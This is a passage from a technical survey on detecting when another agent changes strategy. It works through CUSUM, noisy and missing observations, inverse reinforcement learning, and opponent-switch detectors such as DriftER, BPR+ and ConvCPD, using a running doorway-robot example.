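This amounts to multiplying the CUSUM and its threshold by 0.535, which does not change when the alarms occur. The guaranteed interval is therefore 1000^0.535, or about 40 meetings. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) uses the same rescaling to prove a bound for detectors that monitor several signals at once.

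| Observer | Threshold | Guaranteed false-alarm interval | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misreading | 6.9 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 10% misread, corrected | 6.9 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10% misread, ignored | 6.9 | 40 | 31 |
| 10% misread, ignored, higher threshold | 12.9 | 1,000 | 58 |

The real intervals between false alarms are longer than the guaranteed ones. With the same approximation as before, the observer that ignores the misreading raises a false alarm about once every 860 meetings, compared with once every 10,000 when the camera makes no errors. It can restore the guarantee by raising its threshold, but it then reacts slightly more slowly than an observer that corrects for the errors.

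According to *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016), CUSUM keeps its false-alarm guarantee when only the assumed behaviour after the change is wrong. The guarantee depends only on the probabilities expected before the change.

An observer should also avoid correcting for camera errors twice. If it estimated its model from the same camera's recordings, its estimate is already the recorded rate of 0.74, and converting that again would give 0.69. It can then detect a change without knowing the camera's error rate, but it needs that rate to work out the true yielding probability and choose its action.

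### When observations are missing

If the camera misses 30 per cent of meetings purely at random, the observer can ignore them. Each remaining meeting provides as much evidence as before, so the delay grows from 31 meetings to 31/0.7, or about 44. *Online network change point detection with missing values and temporal dependence* (2021) describes a similar effect in networks, where missing entries act like extra variance and proportionally lengthen the shortest achievable delay.

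Skipping gaps is unsafe when they depend on what the agent did. Suppose the camera sees every yield but misses half of the refusals, because the door often hides a robot that refuses. After the probability of yielding falls to 0.5, yields make up 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, of the recorded actions. The CUSUM designed for a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 then has almost no upward drift and takes roughly 200 meetings to raise an alarm, by which time the observer has lost about 100 points. If the observer instead treats a gap as a third kind of reading, it loses no information. Only a refusal can cause a gap here, so a gap counts as +0.916, the same as a visible refusal, and the delay returns to 31 meetings.

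Sometimes the observer chooses to skip observations to save power or time. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) proposes a detector with two thresholds, one for raising the alarm and one for deciding whether to take the next observation. In simulations, this detector needed far fewer observations than one that skipped them at random.

An observer may never see the other agent's actions, but it can still compare models of that agent by using the actions' effects on the environment. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, give an agent a library of models, each combining a possible task with a possible teammate. The agent calculates how likely its latest partial view of the environment was under each model, averaging over the possible states, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Across eleven domains, the average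 belief in the correct model reached about 70 per cent after 10 steps and 90 per cent after 20. The correct model was always in the library, so these figures don't show what would happen with an unfamiliar teammate.

### Inferring rewards from a noisy record

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer with a noisy sensor might replace each reading with the most likely state and action, then apply the usual method. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) shows that this can leave an error that no amount of data removes. At the doorway, the most likely action is always the recorded one, so the estimated yielding probability settles at 0.74 as the record grows.

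Expectation-maximisation avoids this by counting each reading as a mixture of the actions that could have caused it. Suppose the observer has recorded 74 yields in 100 meetings, knows that the error rate is 10 per cent, and starts by guessing *p* = 0.5. Each recorded yield then counts as 0.9 of a yield and each recorded refusal as 0.1, for a total of 69.2 yields. The new estimate of *p* is 0.692, which changes these weights. Repeating the calculation gives 0.757, then 0.781, and eventually 0.8.

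Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, apply the method to whole sequences of states and actions. In their main task, a robot must learn how another robot patrols a corridor and then reach a goal without being seen. It hides in a room where it can usually hear the patroller but not see it. The loudness of the sound indicates the distance, and the way loudness changes indicates the movement. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, moving forward and turning around. The method has four steps:

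1. Choose initial reward weights at random and compute the policy that would be optimal under them.
2. Work out how probable each possible sequence of states and actions is, given the sounds. This probability is proportional to the product, over all steps, of the observation probability, the policy's probability for the action and the probability of the resulting move. Use these probabilities to compute the expected number of times each feature occurred.
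3. Find new weights that reproduce those expected counts, choosing the most random distribution over sequences that does so, and compute a new policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the expected counts stop changing.

There are usually too many sequences to list, so the robot samples them using Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one state or action at a time. The rules of movement help correct sensor errors. The method gives almost no weight to a sequence in which the patroller jumps to the far end of the corridor and back, even if one reading suggests it.

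In simulations of the patrol task and a similar drone task, this method was more accurate than taking the most likely state and action for each reading, especially when the noise was severe. With physical robots, it succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 4 of 10 for the simpler method and 1 of 10 for attacking at a random time. With so few runs, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

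Expectation-maximisation can be slow and can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, search directly for the reward weights with the highest probability given the record, which is known as a maximum a posteriori estimate. Their procedure handles both noise and occlusion, where something blocks the view:

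1. Give each reward weight a prior distribution, and draw initial weights from it.
2. Compute the Boltzmann policy for those weights.
3. For each blocked step, search forwards and backwards from the visible steps to find what could have happened in between.
4. Compute the probability of the visible readings by summing over those possibilities and over all the states and actions that could have produced the readings. The summing is what "marginal" refers to.
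5. Adjust the weights in the direction that most increases this probability times the prior, and repeat until they settle.

They compared the method with an expectation-maximisation method, to which they added the same observation model. The first test used a simulated four-by-four grid in which a drone watched a fugitive. When the fugitive reached the goal, the drone's sensors placed it in the wrong square 30 per cent of the time. The new method inferred the reward more accurately, and its advantage grew as more of the route was hidden.

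In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions from 12 recordings of a person doing the job. The vision system was wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and passers-by blocked the view about four times per recording. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions. With the new method, it made 9 mistakes, and 92 per cent of the onions it put in the bin were blemished. With the older method, it made 19 mistakes, and 61.5 per cent of the onions it put in the bin were blemished. The new method also learned more than ten times faster in this test, though it was slightly slower in the grid.

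Later work handles records that lack a whole kind of information. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers rewards that depend on past events, such as having already collected a parcel, when the learner cannot see the agent's internal record of those events. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) works without recorded actions. A robot learned from camera observations to pick up and place an object with 82 per cent success in under 40 minutes. With the same number of demonstrations and the same practice, its success rate was 12 per cent when it learned by copying recorded actions.

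Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider information that the observed agent had but the observer lacks. In their example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, standard IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The record fits both accounts equally well, so the choice depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. (A low β describes such a record without explaining it.)

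Their method assumes the doctors had good reasons for their actions. It first infers one reward function from the recorded data, then holds it fixed and finds the smallest extra reward, specific to each patient, that would make the recorded actions look nearly optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, this extra reward was 1.2 or 1.1 when the data omitted one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they omitted two. With real intensive-care records, it was 13.7 when the method used only the time and 5.6 when it used all the recorded measurements.

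In the intensive-care test, the share of treatment decisions that the model matched also rose, from 63 to 89 per cent with all measurements. This is weaker evidence, because each patient had 120 adjustable numbers fitted to those same decisions. The size of the addition is more informative, but it measures missing information only if the doctors were acting well.

### When the error rate is unknown

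Bogert and colleagues assume that the observer knows its observation model, and leave estimating it to future work. An observer without that knowledge can learn only the recorded rate, *r*, from the doorway record. If the camera's error rate is *e*, then *r* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, so a recorded rate of 0.74 fits *p* = 0.74 with no camera errors, *p* = 0.8 with a 10 per cent error rate, or *p* = 0.9 with a 20 per cent error rate.

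The observer may not need to know which is right. If it is sure that the error rate is at most 20 per cent, *p* lies between 0.74 and 0.9, and going first is best throughout that range. With a recorded rate of 0.62, however, *p* lies between 0.62 and 0.70, and the best action depends on the error rate.

Knowing an upper limit on the error rate is also enough to set a safe trigger. If the robot yields with probability 0.8 and the error rate is between 0 and 20 per cent, the recorded yielding rate is between 0.68 and 0.8. As with an uncertain yielding probability, the observer can set its bets to be fair at the lowest rate, 0.68. This keeps the guarantee of 1,000 meetings throughout the range, but detecting a fall to 0.5 then takes about 100 meetings.

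A third option is to calibrate the trigger on a period when the robot had not changed. *Robust Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Models* (2023) chooses a multiplier for the evidence so that the bet would have been fair over a sample from that period. An observer who had recorded 26 refusals in 100 meetings would get the same multiplier as above, 0.535, without knowing the camera's error rate. The sample has to be large. If the 100 meetings had included only 22 refusals, which is well within chance, the observer would choose 0.84, and its true guarantee would be about 80 meetings instead of 1,000.

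*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) used simulations of yes-or-no data to test a CUSUM whose assumed rates before and after the change were both 0.1 too high. The CUSUM performed substantially worse than a detector that does not need to know the original rate.

### Telling a faulty sensor from a changed agent

Suppose the recorded rate falls from 0.74 to 0.62. The robot's yielding probability may have fallen to 0.65, in which case the observer should wait. Or the robot may not have changed and the camera's error rate may have risen to 30 per cent, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, in which case the observer should continue to go first. If meetings are independent, every possible camera record has the same probability under both explanations, so no test of these records can distinguish them, however many are collected.

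The observer can use its rewards to tell these two explanations apart. Whenever it goes first, it can work out from its reward what the other robot really did, and check the camera against that. If the camera has deteriorated, the camera and the reward will disagree at 30 per cent of meetings instead of 10 per cent. The rate of disagreement and the true yielding rate together give odds of 20 to 1 for the right explanation after about 15 meetings on average. Even if the robot has changed, the observer loses less than one point by going first that many times.

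A second camera would also help. If the two cameras are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree at 18 per cent of meetings when each has an error rate of 10 per cent, and at 42 per cent when each has an error rate of 30 per cent, however the robot behaves. But if glare affects both cameras at once, they can agree and both be wrong. Records of other robots provide another check, because a camera fault would affect those too.

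*Opponent State Inference Under Partial Observability* (Kleisarchaki, 2026) describes a related ambiguity in Formula 1. A car ahead may be slower than expected because its driver is secretly saving energy, or because its battery can deliver no more power. Attacking would be a mistake in the first case and an opportunity in the second, but the speed readings are almost the same. Throttle use distinguishes the two cases. While the car is slower than usual, a driver who is saving energy is at full throttle about 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 per cent when the battery is the limit.

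With this measurement included, a model distinguished the two cases 89.4 per cent of the time in simulated races. The simulation followed the model's assumptions, including that measurement errors are independent. Kleisarchaki warns that speed and sector time are linked in real races, so treating them as independent counts the same evidence twice and makes the model overconfident.

If the noise consists of isolated accidents, the observer can also wait to see whether the deviation persists. Au and Nau's program for the prisoner's dilemma looks for rules that the other player follows without exception, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. When a move breaks a rule, the program keeps the rule but counts consecutive violations, returning the count to zero if the player follows the rule the next time it applies. The most successful version dropped a rule only after more than four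 violations in a row. In a 200-round game where 10 per cent of moves go wrong, the probability of at least one run of two accidents is 84 per cent, while the probability of at least one run of four is 1.8 per cent.

In a 2005 competition with that noise level, this version came third of 165 programs. Each of the two programs ahead of it had help from a team of others that sacrificed their own scores. The competition's noise consisted entirely of mis-implementations, but waiting would also filter out isolated misreadings. Waiting can't identify a camera that has become permanently worse, because that deviation persists too. It also doesn't suit a robot that yields with probability 0.8, because that robot has no strict rule to break.

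An accident can also affect the observer's own move. Au and Nau (2006) explain in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* that the two players then remember the same round differently. If the doorway observer means to wait but rolls forward, the other robot may respond to the apparent aggression by refusing next time. The observer will see this refusal as unprovoked unless it records what it did as well as what it intended.

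Waiting to update the model also gives the other agent a chance to cheat. Au and Nau point out that a player could cooperate most of the time and occasionally defect on purpose, and their program would treat each defection as an accident.

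## Detecting a switch of strategy from states, actions and rewards

Au and Nau's program drops a rule only after several violations in a row, so that it doesn't react to accidents. Other researchers have built detectors for when an agent that has followed one fixed strategy for some time switches to another. Some use changes in the state from one step to the next, some use the other agent's actions, and some use only the observer's own rewards. More recent detectors include neural networks that learn to recognize a switch from simulated examples.

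Published tests usually report how much reward the observer earned or how soon it noticed a switch, but seldom how often it raised false alarms. A low threshold alone can make a detector look fast, so the doorway example is useful for comparing rules at the same interval between false alarms.

### Comparing two learned models

Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, describe MDP-CL, a method that treats the other agent as part of the environment. It represents this environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the reward and the probability of each next state for every action in every state. The state has to include whatever the other agent reacts to, such as both players' last moves in a repeated game. The observer learns the agent's strategy by counting how often each state follows each combination of state and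 action.

1. The observer acts at random for *w* rounds and learns a model from them.
2. It computes the best policy against that model and starts to follow it.
3. Every *w* rounds, it learns a second model from later play and measures the distance between the two.
4. If the distance is greater than a threshold κ, it discards both models and returns to the first step. Otherwise it keeps its policy.

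At the doorway, each model amounts to an observed frequency of yielding. Suppose *w* is 25 and κ is 0.3. While the robot keeps yielding with probability 0.8, each frequency has a standard deviation of 0.08, and the two differ by more than 0.3 in a little under 1 per cent of comparisons. After a fall to 0.5, the expected difference is exactly 0.3, so even a comparison that uses only new behaviour detects the change about half the time. A lower κ would catch it more reliably but cause more needless restarts. A longer window would make both estimates more accurate, but the observer would wait longer for each comparison. (AWESOME, an algorithm for agents that learn at the same time, also compares successive stretches of play.)

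MDP-CL assumes that the opponent does not switch while the observer is learning. It also fails to detect some switches, because two strategies can produce the same states while the observer follows its current policy.

### Counting failed predictions

DriftER checks the model after every step instead of waiting for the end of a window. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents*, have the observer learn an MDP as before and use it to predict the next state. Each prediction is either right or wrong. If *p̂* is the share of wrong predictions in the first *i* steps, the observer computes the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate, using the Wilson score:

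upper bound = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*i* + *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*i* + *z*²/4*i*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*i*), with *z* = 1.96.

While the model is right, this bound tends to fall as the record grows. If it rises for *n* steps in a row, the observer concludes that the opponent has switched and learns a new model from the beginning.

In the doorway example, the model puts the probability of yielding at 0.8, so it always predicts a yield and every refusal counts as an error. After 20 refusals in 100 meetings, the upper bound is 0.289. Another refusal raises it to 0.297, and another yield lowers it to 0.286. The bound rises after every error and falls after every correct prediction, except at the very start of a record, so the rule amounts to waiting for *n* refusals in a row.

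If the robot refuses with probability *q*, the average wait for *n* refusals in a row is

(*q*⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.2 this gives the false-alarm interval, and with *q* = 0.5 it gives the delay after a fall in the yielding probability to 0.5. The last column of the table shows the delay of a CUSUM designed for that fall, with its threshold set to give about the same false-alarm interval. (The CUSUM figures again count a refusal as two steps up and a yield as one step down.)

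| Refusals in a row | False-alarm interval (meetings) | Delay (meetings) | CUSUM delay (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 155 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 780 | 30 | 18 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 62 | 26 |

The two rules detect the change almost equally fast if the observer can tolerate a false alarm every 155 meetings. If false alarms must be rarer, the run rule is slower than the CUSUM because a single yield erases all the evidence from earlier refusals. With *n* = 5, the observer loses 31 points before it notices the change, compared with 13 for the CUSUM. Even with a threshold of ln 3,905, the CUSUM has a delay of only about 37 meetings. That threshold guarantees at least 3,905 meetings between false alarms, and in practice the interval is much longer.

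The run rule can also miss a harmful change entirely. If a robot starts to alternate strictly between yielding and refusing, the observer loses half a point per meeting, but the rule never raises an alarm because the robot never refuses twice in a row. The CUSUM rises by 0.446 over every two meetings and raises an alarm after about 30 meetings.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove a guarantee for DriftER under two assumptions. The opponent must not switch during the learning phase, and at each step it must explore or make a mistake with probability at most ε. If *n* is of the order of log δ / log ε, DriftER detects a switch with probability 1 − δ. With this *n*, an opponent that has not switched makes *n* mistakes in a row with probability at most εⁿ, which is about δ. At the doorway, ε is 0.2, so δ = 0.01 gives *n* = 3. But the 1 per cent applies only to one particular set of three meetings,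 and an observer that keeps watching will raise a false alarm every 155 meetings on average.

The right *n* also depends on how predictable the other agent is. DriftER reduces the model's probabilities to a single prediction, so a model that puts the probability of yielding at 0.55 makes the same prediction as one that puts it at 0.95. A robot that yields with probability 0.55 fails to yield three times in a row about once every 18 meetings.

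An earlier version of DriftER required the bound to rise in only *m* of the last *n* steps. In *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues compared this version with MDP-CL in Power TAC, a simulated energy market where brokers bid for electricity. The opposing broker first bid at a limit price of 20 and then raised it to 34, so most of the observer's earlier bids no longer won. MDP-CL compared its models every 25 timeslots. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33.2 timeslots to detect the switch (standard deviation 13.6), and MDP-CL took 85.0 (standard deviation 55.0).

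DriftER also traded more energy, but its average profit was slightly lower than MDP-CL's (253 against 261). When the researchers added noise to the opponent's bids, DriftER averaged 256 and MDP-CL 260. The opponent earned less against DriftER, with a profit of 229 in the noisy case compared with 306 against MDP-CL. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the small differences between the two methods' profits are real, and the comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose the threshold that gave MDP-CL the best accuracy at that window length, and they note that the best window length depends on the game and is known only after the game ends.

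### A running error that decays

Everett's Switching Agent Model (SAM), from *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses another agent's actions to detect a switch. It aims to handle both gradual changes and sudden shifts in behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent follows a certain policy, keeps a running total of how far the agent's actions depart from that policy, and infers a switch when the total crosses a threshold. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) write in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that SAM suits agents that always take the same action in a given state, and that it lacks an exact formula for how the total decays.

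Their own detector, OPS-DeMo, provides one and extends the idea to agents that choose at random. The observer starts with a bank of policies that the other agent might follow, and a response to each that it has learned in advance. For each policy *m* in the bank, the error at one step is the total variation distance between the policy's probabilities and the action taken. This simplifies to

*e* = 1 − *m*(*a* | *s*).

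Even an agent that follows the policy produces errors. Its average error is

*e*_f = Σ *m*(*a* | *s*) (1 − *m*(*a* | *s*)),

summed over all actions. For an agent that doesn't follow the policy, Mridul and colleagues assume that each of the *k* possible actions is equally likely, which gives an average error of *e*_nf = (*k* − 1)/*k*. The amount subtracted at each step lies between the two:

*d* = α*e*_f + (1 − α)*e*_nf.

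The strictness factor α is a number between 0 and 1. After each action, the observer adds *e* − *d* to the policy's running error, which may not fall below zero or rise above the threshold. If the running error of the assumed policy reaches the threshold, the observer switches to the policy with the lowest running error. It then halves that policy's error so that it does not switch again too quickly.

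In the doorway model, a yield has an error of 0.2 and a refusal an error of 0.8. A compliant robot yields with probability 0.8, so its average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average for a non-compliant robot is assumed to be 0.5. With α = 0.9, the observer subtracts 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.338 from the error at each meeting, so a refusal raises the running error by 0.462 and a yield lowers it by 0.138. On average, the running error falls by 0.018 per meeting while the model is right, and rises by 0.162 per meeting once the robot's probability of yielding drops to 0.5.

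With two actions and a model that never changes its prediction, this rule has the same form as a CUSUM, and α determines which change it detects best. A CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 0.5 in the probability of yielding gives a refusal 1.95 times the weight of a yield. The running error gives the same ratio when α is about 0.54. With α = 0.9 the ratio is 3.35, which suits a fall to about 0.74. With one false alarm about every 4,000 meetings, the running error with α = 0.9 takes roughly 40 meetings to detect a fall to 0.5, which is slower than a CUSUM designed for that change but faster than waiting for five refusals in a row.

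A higher α makes the running error rise faster after a switch, and it improved accuracy in Mridul and colleagues' tests of values from 0.8 to 0.99. They warn that it can also make natural randomness look like a switch. In the doorway example, with a threshold of 5, raising α from 0.8 to 0.99 shortens the delay in detecting a fall to 0.5 from roughly 34 meetings to 28, but it also shortens the interval between false alarms from roughly 8,000 meetings to 500.

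The rule does not detect when an agent becomes more predictable. If the robot begins to yield every time, the error is 0.2 at every meeting, below the 0.32 expected from a compliant robot, so the running error stays near zero however long this continues. Missing the change is harmless here, because the observer should keep going first. But suppose the model's probability of yielding had been 0.6, so that the observer was waiting. The average error would be 0.48 for a compliant robot and 0.4 for one that always yields, so the rule would again miss the change. The observer would go on waiting and miss out on a full point at every meeting.

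Adding a policy of always yielding to the bank would not help, because OPS-DeMo looks for a better policy only after the running error for the assumed one reaches the threshold. Comparing the likelihoods of the two policies would reveal the change. Each yield is 1.25 times as likely from a robot that always yields as from one that yields with probability 0.8, so 14 yields in a row favour the new policy by more than 20 to 1. The running error also cannot detect a switch when the assumed policy gives every action the same probability, because the error and the amount subtracted are then always equal.

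Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a ten-by-ten grid where two predators had to catch two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey to leave to it. The second predator earned an average reward of 90.0 per episode with OPS-DeMo, compared with 60.1 when it used a single policy learned by a standard algorithm. The standard deviation was also lower with OPS-DeMo, at 18.8 compared with 53.0.

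The single policy did not depend on the partner's recent actions, so the experiment mainly shows that tracking the partner helps. It does not compare OPS-DeMo with another detector, and the partner used only the two policies in the bank. Mridul and colleagues do not report detection delays or false-alarm rates.

### Recognising a strategy from rewards

An observer can also try to recognise a strategy from the rewards it earns against it. Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, developed BPR+ from Bayesian policy reuse, a method for choosing among policies that an agent already has. The observer knows several opponent strategies and the best policy against each. For every pair of strategy τ and policy π, it also has a performance model, P(*u* | τ, π), which gives the probability of earning reward *u*. After each round,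 it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

β_new(τ) ∝ P(*u* | τ, π) β_old(τ).

This is the same update as for a belief over types, except that the evidence is the observer's reward instead of the other agent's action. It is also just as slow to detect a switch. Suppose the observer at first thinks the courteous robot (yielding probability 0.9) and the hurried one (0.3) equally likely. If the observer goes first 50 times and earns +1 each time, the odds in favour of the courteous robot reach 3⁵⁰ to 1. Each refusal, which gives the observer a reward of −2, divides those odds by 7. If the robot then switched to the hurried type and at first refused every time, the observer would need 29 refusals before it thought the hurried type more likely.

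BPR+ avoids this by adding a small amount γ to every belief, so that none can fall to zero. If the floor is about 1 per cent, the odds in favour of the courteous robot never exceed 99 to 1, and three refusals are enough to reverse them. The floor plays the same role as the reset at zero in a CUSUM, but it also causes false alarms. A robot that is still courteous refuses three times in a row about once every 1,100 meetings, and the observer then wrongly concludes that it has become hurried.

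A belief over known strategies cannot show that the opponent is using an unknown one, so BPR+ has a separate trigger for learning a new model. For each known strategy, the observer calculates how probable its reward in each of the last *n* rounds was under that strategy, then averages these probabilities. If the average is below a threshold ρ for every known strategy, the observer starts learning one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues chose *n* = 7 and ρ = 0.8 by trial for their experiments.

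These values would not work at the doorway. If the robot is exactly the courteous type, six yields and one refusal give an average probability of (6 × 0.9 + 0.1)/7, or 0.79. The hurried type's average is even lower, so a single refusal is enough to trigger learning. The observer would have a 52 per cent chance of wrongly starting to learn a new strategy within the first seven meetings. A suitable ρ depends on how random the known strategies are, so the designer should set it from the average that each strategy would produce if the agent were using it.

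The experiments used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 4, and the cooperator earned nothing. The opponent switched among three strategies:

- Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.
- Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.
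- Bully always defects.

When the opponent switched from Tit-for-Tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the change within three rounds. A version of MDP-CL that was also given the possible strategies took more than 30 rounds to reach the best reward. Across the six possible switches, each halfway through a game of 100 rounds, BPR+ averaged 2.23 points per round, the MDP-CL version 2.00, and an ideal player that was always told the opponent's strategy 2.33. In a longer test, BPR+ started with no information about the strategies and had to learn them during play. It averaged 2.17 points, against 2.11 for the MDP-CL version.

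Some switches left the rewards unchanged. An observer that cooperates earns 3 points against both Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov, so it loses no points by missing a switch between them. It does lose points if it misses a switch from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, because it has learned to defect against Bully. Tit-for-Tat responds by defecting too, so the observer keeps earning 1 point per round when it could earn 3 by cooperating. A version of BPR+ that never tried another action missed this switch and averaged 0.99 points over the game, compared with 2.00 for the ideal player. Continued exploration, which the researchers call drift exploration, raised the average to 1.67.

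### Adding actions to the reward evidence

Rewards can also fail to identify the new strategy after the observer has noticed that something is wrong. Suppose two agents each choose one of six plans and earn a reward only if their plans match. When the observer earns zero, it can rule out only the plan it chose, because the reward would be the same for any of the other five. The observer has to try its responses one after another, and the other agent may switch again before the observer finds the right one.

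Zheng, Meng and colleagues, in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, address this problem in Deep BPR+. During each episode, a neural network estimates the other agent's current policy from its actions. The observer computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*(τ) between this estimate and each known strategy, and gives each strategy the weight

*p*(τ) = Σ *D*(τ′) / *D*(τ),

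where the sum runs over all known strategies τ′. If the divergences from three strategies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, the weights are 10, 5 and 1.4. The combined belief multiplies this weight by the reward evidence:

β_new(τ) ∝ *p*(τ) P(*u* | τ, π) β_old(τ).

Zheng and colleagues compared Deep BPR+ with BPR+ in a grid game, a navigation game and simple soccer. The other agent had six policies in the grid game and five in each of the other two, and switched among them every few episodes. Over ten random seeds, Deep BPR+ identified the other agent's policy more accurately than BPR+. It stayed fairly accurate when switches became more frequent, while BPR+ got much worse. As they describe it, Deep BPR+ changes its response only between episodes, so it can't respond to a switch in the middle of an episode until the next one. It also detects unknown strategies the way BPR+ does, from rewards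 alone.

The multiplication treats the actions and the reward as independent evidence, which they often aren't. If the doorway observer goes first and the other robot refuses, the refusal and the loss of 2 points are the same event, so counting both makes the observer more confident than the evidence justifies. The action weight is also a ratio of distances, not a probability of the observed actions, so it doesn't get stronger as the episode gets longer, though it should. Deep BPR+ therefore supports the claim that action data help identify a strategy more strongly than the claim that its beliefs are well calibrated.

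If an observer sees every state and action correctly and knows its own reward function, it learns nothing more about the other agent from its rewards, because it could have calculated them from the states and actions. Rewards become useful when the record of actions is incomplete or wrong. The table gives examples of changes that appear in one kind of evidence, in both or in neither.

| Change in the other agent | What the observer is doing | Visible in the actions? | Visible in the rewards? |
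|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops yielding | Going first | Yes | Yes |
| The robot starts yielding | Waiting | Yes | No, it receives 0 either way |
| The robot stops yielding, but a dirty lens records refusals as yields | Going first | No | Yes |
| Bully becomes Tit-for-Tat | Defecting | No | No |

An observer's rewards can also change when the other agent's strategy has not. If the building's owner narrowed the doorway and the observer began to scrape the frame, its rewards would fall even though the other robot still yielded as often. A detector that uses only rewards would falsely detect a switch in the other robot's strategy.

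### Networks that learn to recognise a switch

The designer of any of these rules has to decide what a switch looks like. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, instead trained a neural network on simulated switches. Their detector, ConvCPD, starts from a known set of types. After each of the teammate's actions, the observer records the probability of that action under each type. The probabilities from the last *w* steps form a grid with one row for each type and one column for each step. If the teammate switches, the high values move from one row to another, and a network of the kind used to classify images can learn to detect this change.

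The network chooses between "no switch" and every possible switch from one type to another, which makes 6 × 5 + 1 = 31 possible answers for six types. Because it detects breaks in the middle of the grid, it can report a switch only about *w*/2 steps after the switch happens. A wider grid increases this delay but gives the network more evidence. Its accuracy was 88 per cent with 20 steps, 72 per cent with 16, 53 per cent with 14 and 22 per cent with 10.

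Ravula and colleagues tested the detector in a game where two predators had to capture the same prey out of six stationary ones. The teammate's type was the prey it was pursuing, and it sometimes changed its target. Averaged over 150 trials, the team finished fastest when the observer always knew the target, and next fastest when it used the 20-step grid. With the less accurate 14-step and 10-step grids, the team took longer than one whose observer ignored switches.

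Ravula and colleagues also ran the detector with teammates that never switched, which shows how much false alarms slow the team. With 20 steps, the team finished about as quickly as it did without a detector. It took longer with 14 or 10 steps, and also with a Bayesian change-point detector. In the games with real switches, the team using the Bayesian detector was the slowest. They attribute this to the detector's assumption that the data between two switches come from one fixed distribution, whereas a predator's action probabilities change as it moves around the grid. A CUSUM or an e-detector that used the probabilities for each situation would not have this weakness, but they did not test one.

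The observer also had access to every teammate type and a simulator to generate 10,000 training examples. The results do not show how the network would respond to a teammate whose type was outside that set.

*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied switches in a simulation of two robot arms that share a workspace. The observer's arm picked up and moved objects. The other arm helped it, competed for the object, blocked its way or hardly moved, and switched behaviour once per episode. The detector, UA-ToM, adds a small network to a robot controller without retraining the controller. The network keeps a running summary of the interaction, compares it with recent observations and with typical examples of each behaviour, and measures the error in its prediction of the other arm's next action. It uses these comparisons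 and the prediction error to compute the probability that a switch has just occurred.

Over 1,200 episodes, UA-ToM detected 85.7 per cent of switches within three steps, or 150 milliseconds. Two other recent network designs, Mamba and the Transformer, detected 85.0 and 82.5 per cent. Bayesian online change-point detection, applied to the prediction errors of another network, detected 58.1 per cent, and the weakest method detected 30.4 per cent. With a tolerance of five steps instead of three, every method detected every switch, so the measured differences between methods depended heavily on the tolerance chosen.

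The reported delays are harder to interpret. UA-ToM's median delay was 2 steps and three-quarters of its delays were at most 3, but its average delay was 9.9. That average cannot have been computed from the same detections as the perfect score with a five-step tolerance, because none of those delays could be longer than 5. Naik and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their tolerance also extends in both directions, so an alarm up to three steps before the switch counts as a success, even though the other arm has not changed yet.

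The UA-ToM paper reports no separate false-alarm rate. The nearest figure is an F1 score of 0.558, from a single training run. F1 is high only if a detector both finds most of the switches and raises few false alarms. A score of 0.558 could mean that UA-ToM found every switch but 61 per cent of its alarms were false, or that it raised no false alarms but missed 61 per cent of the switches. Without knowing which is closer to the truth, a designer cannot compare the detector directly with a CUSUM.

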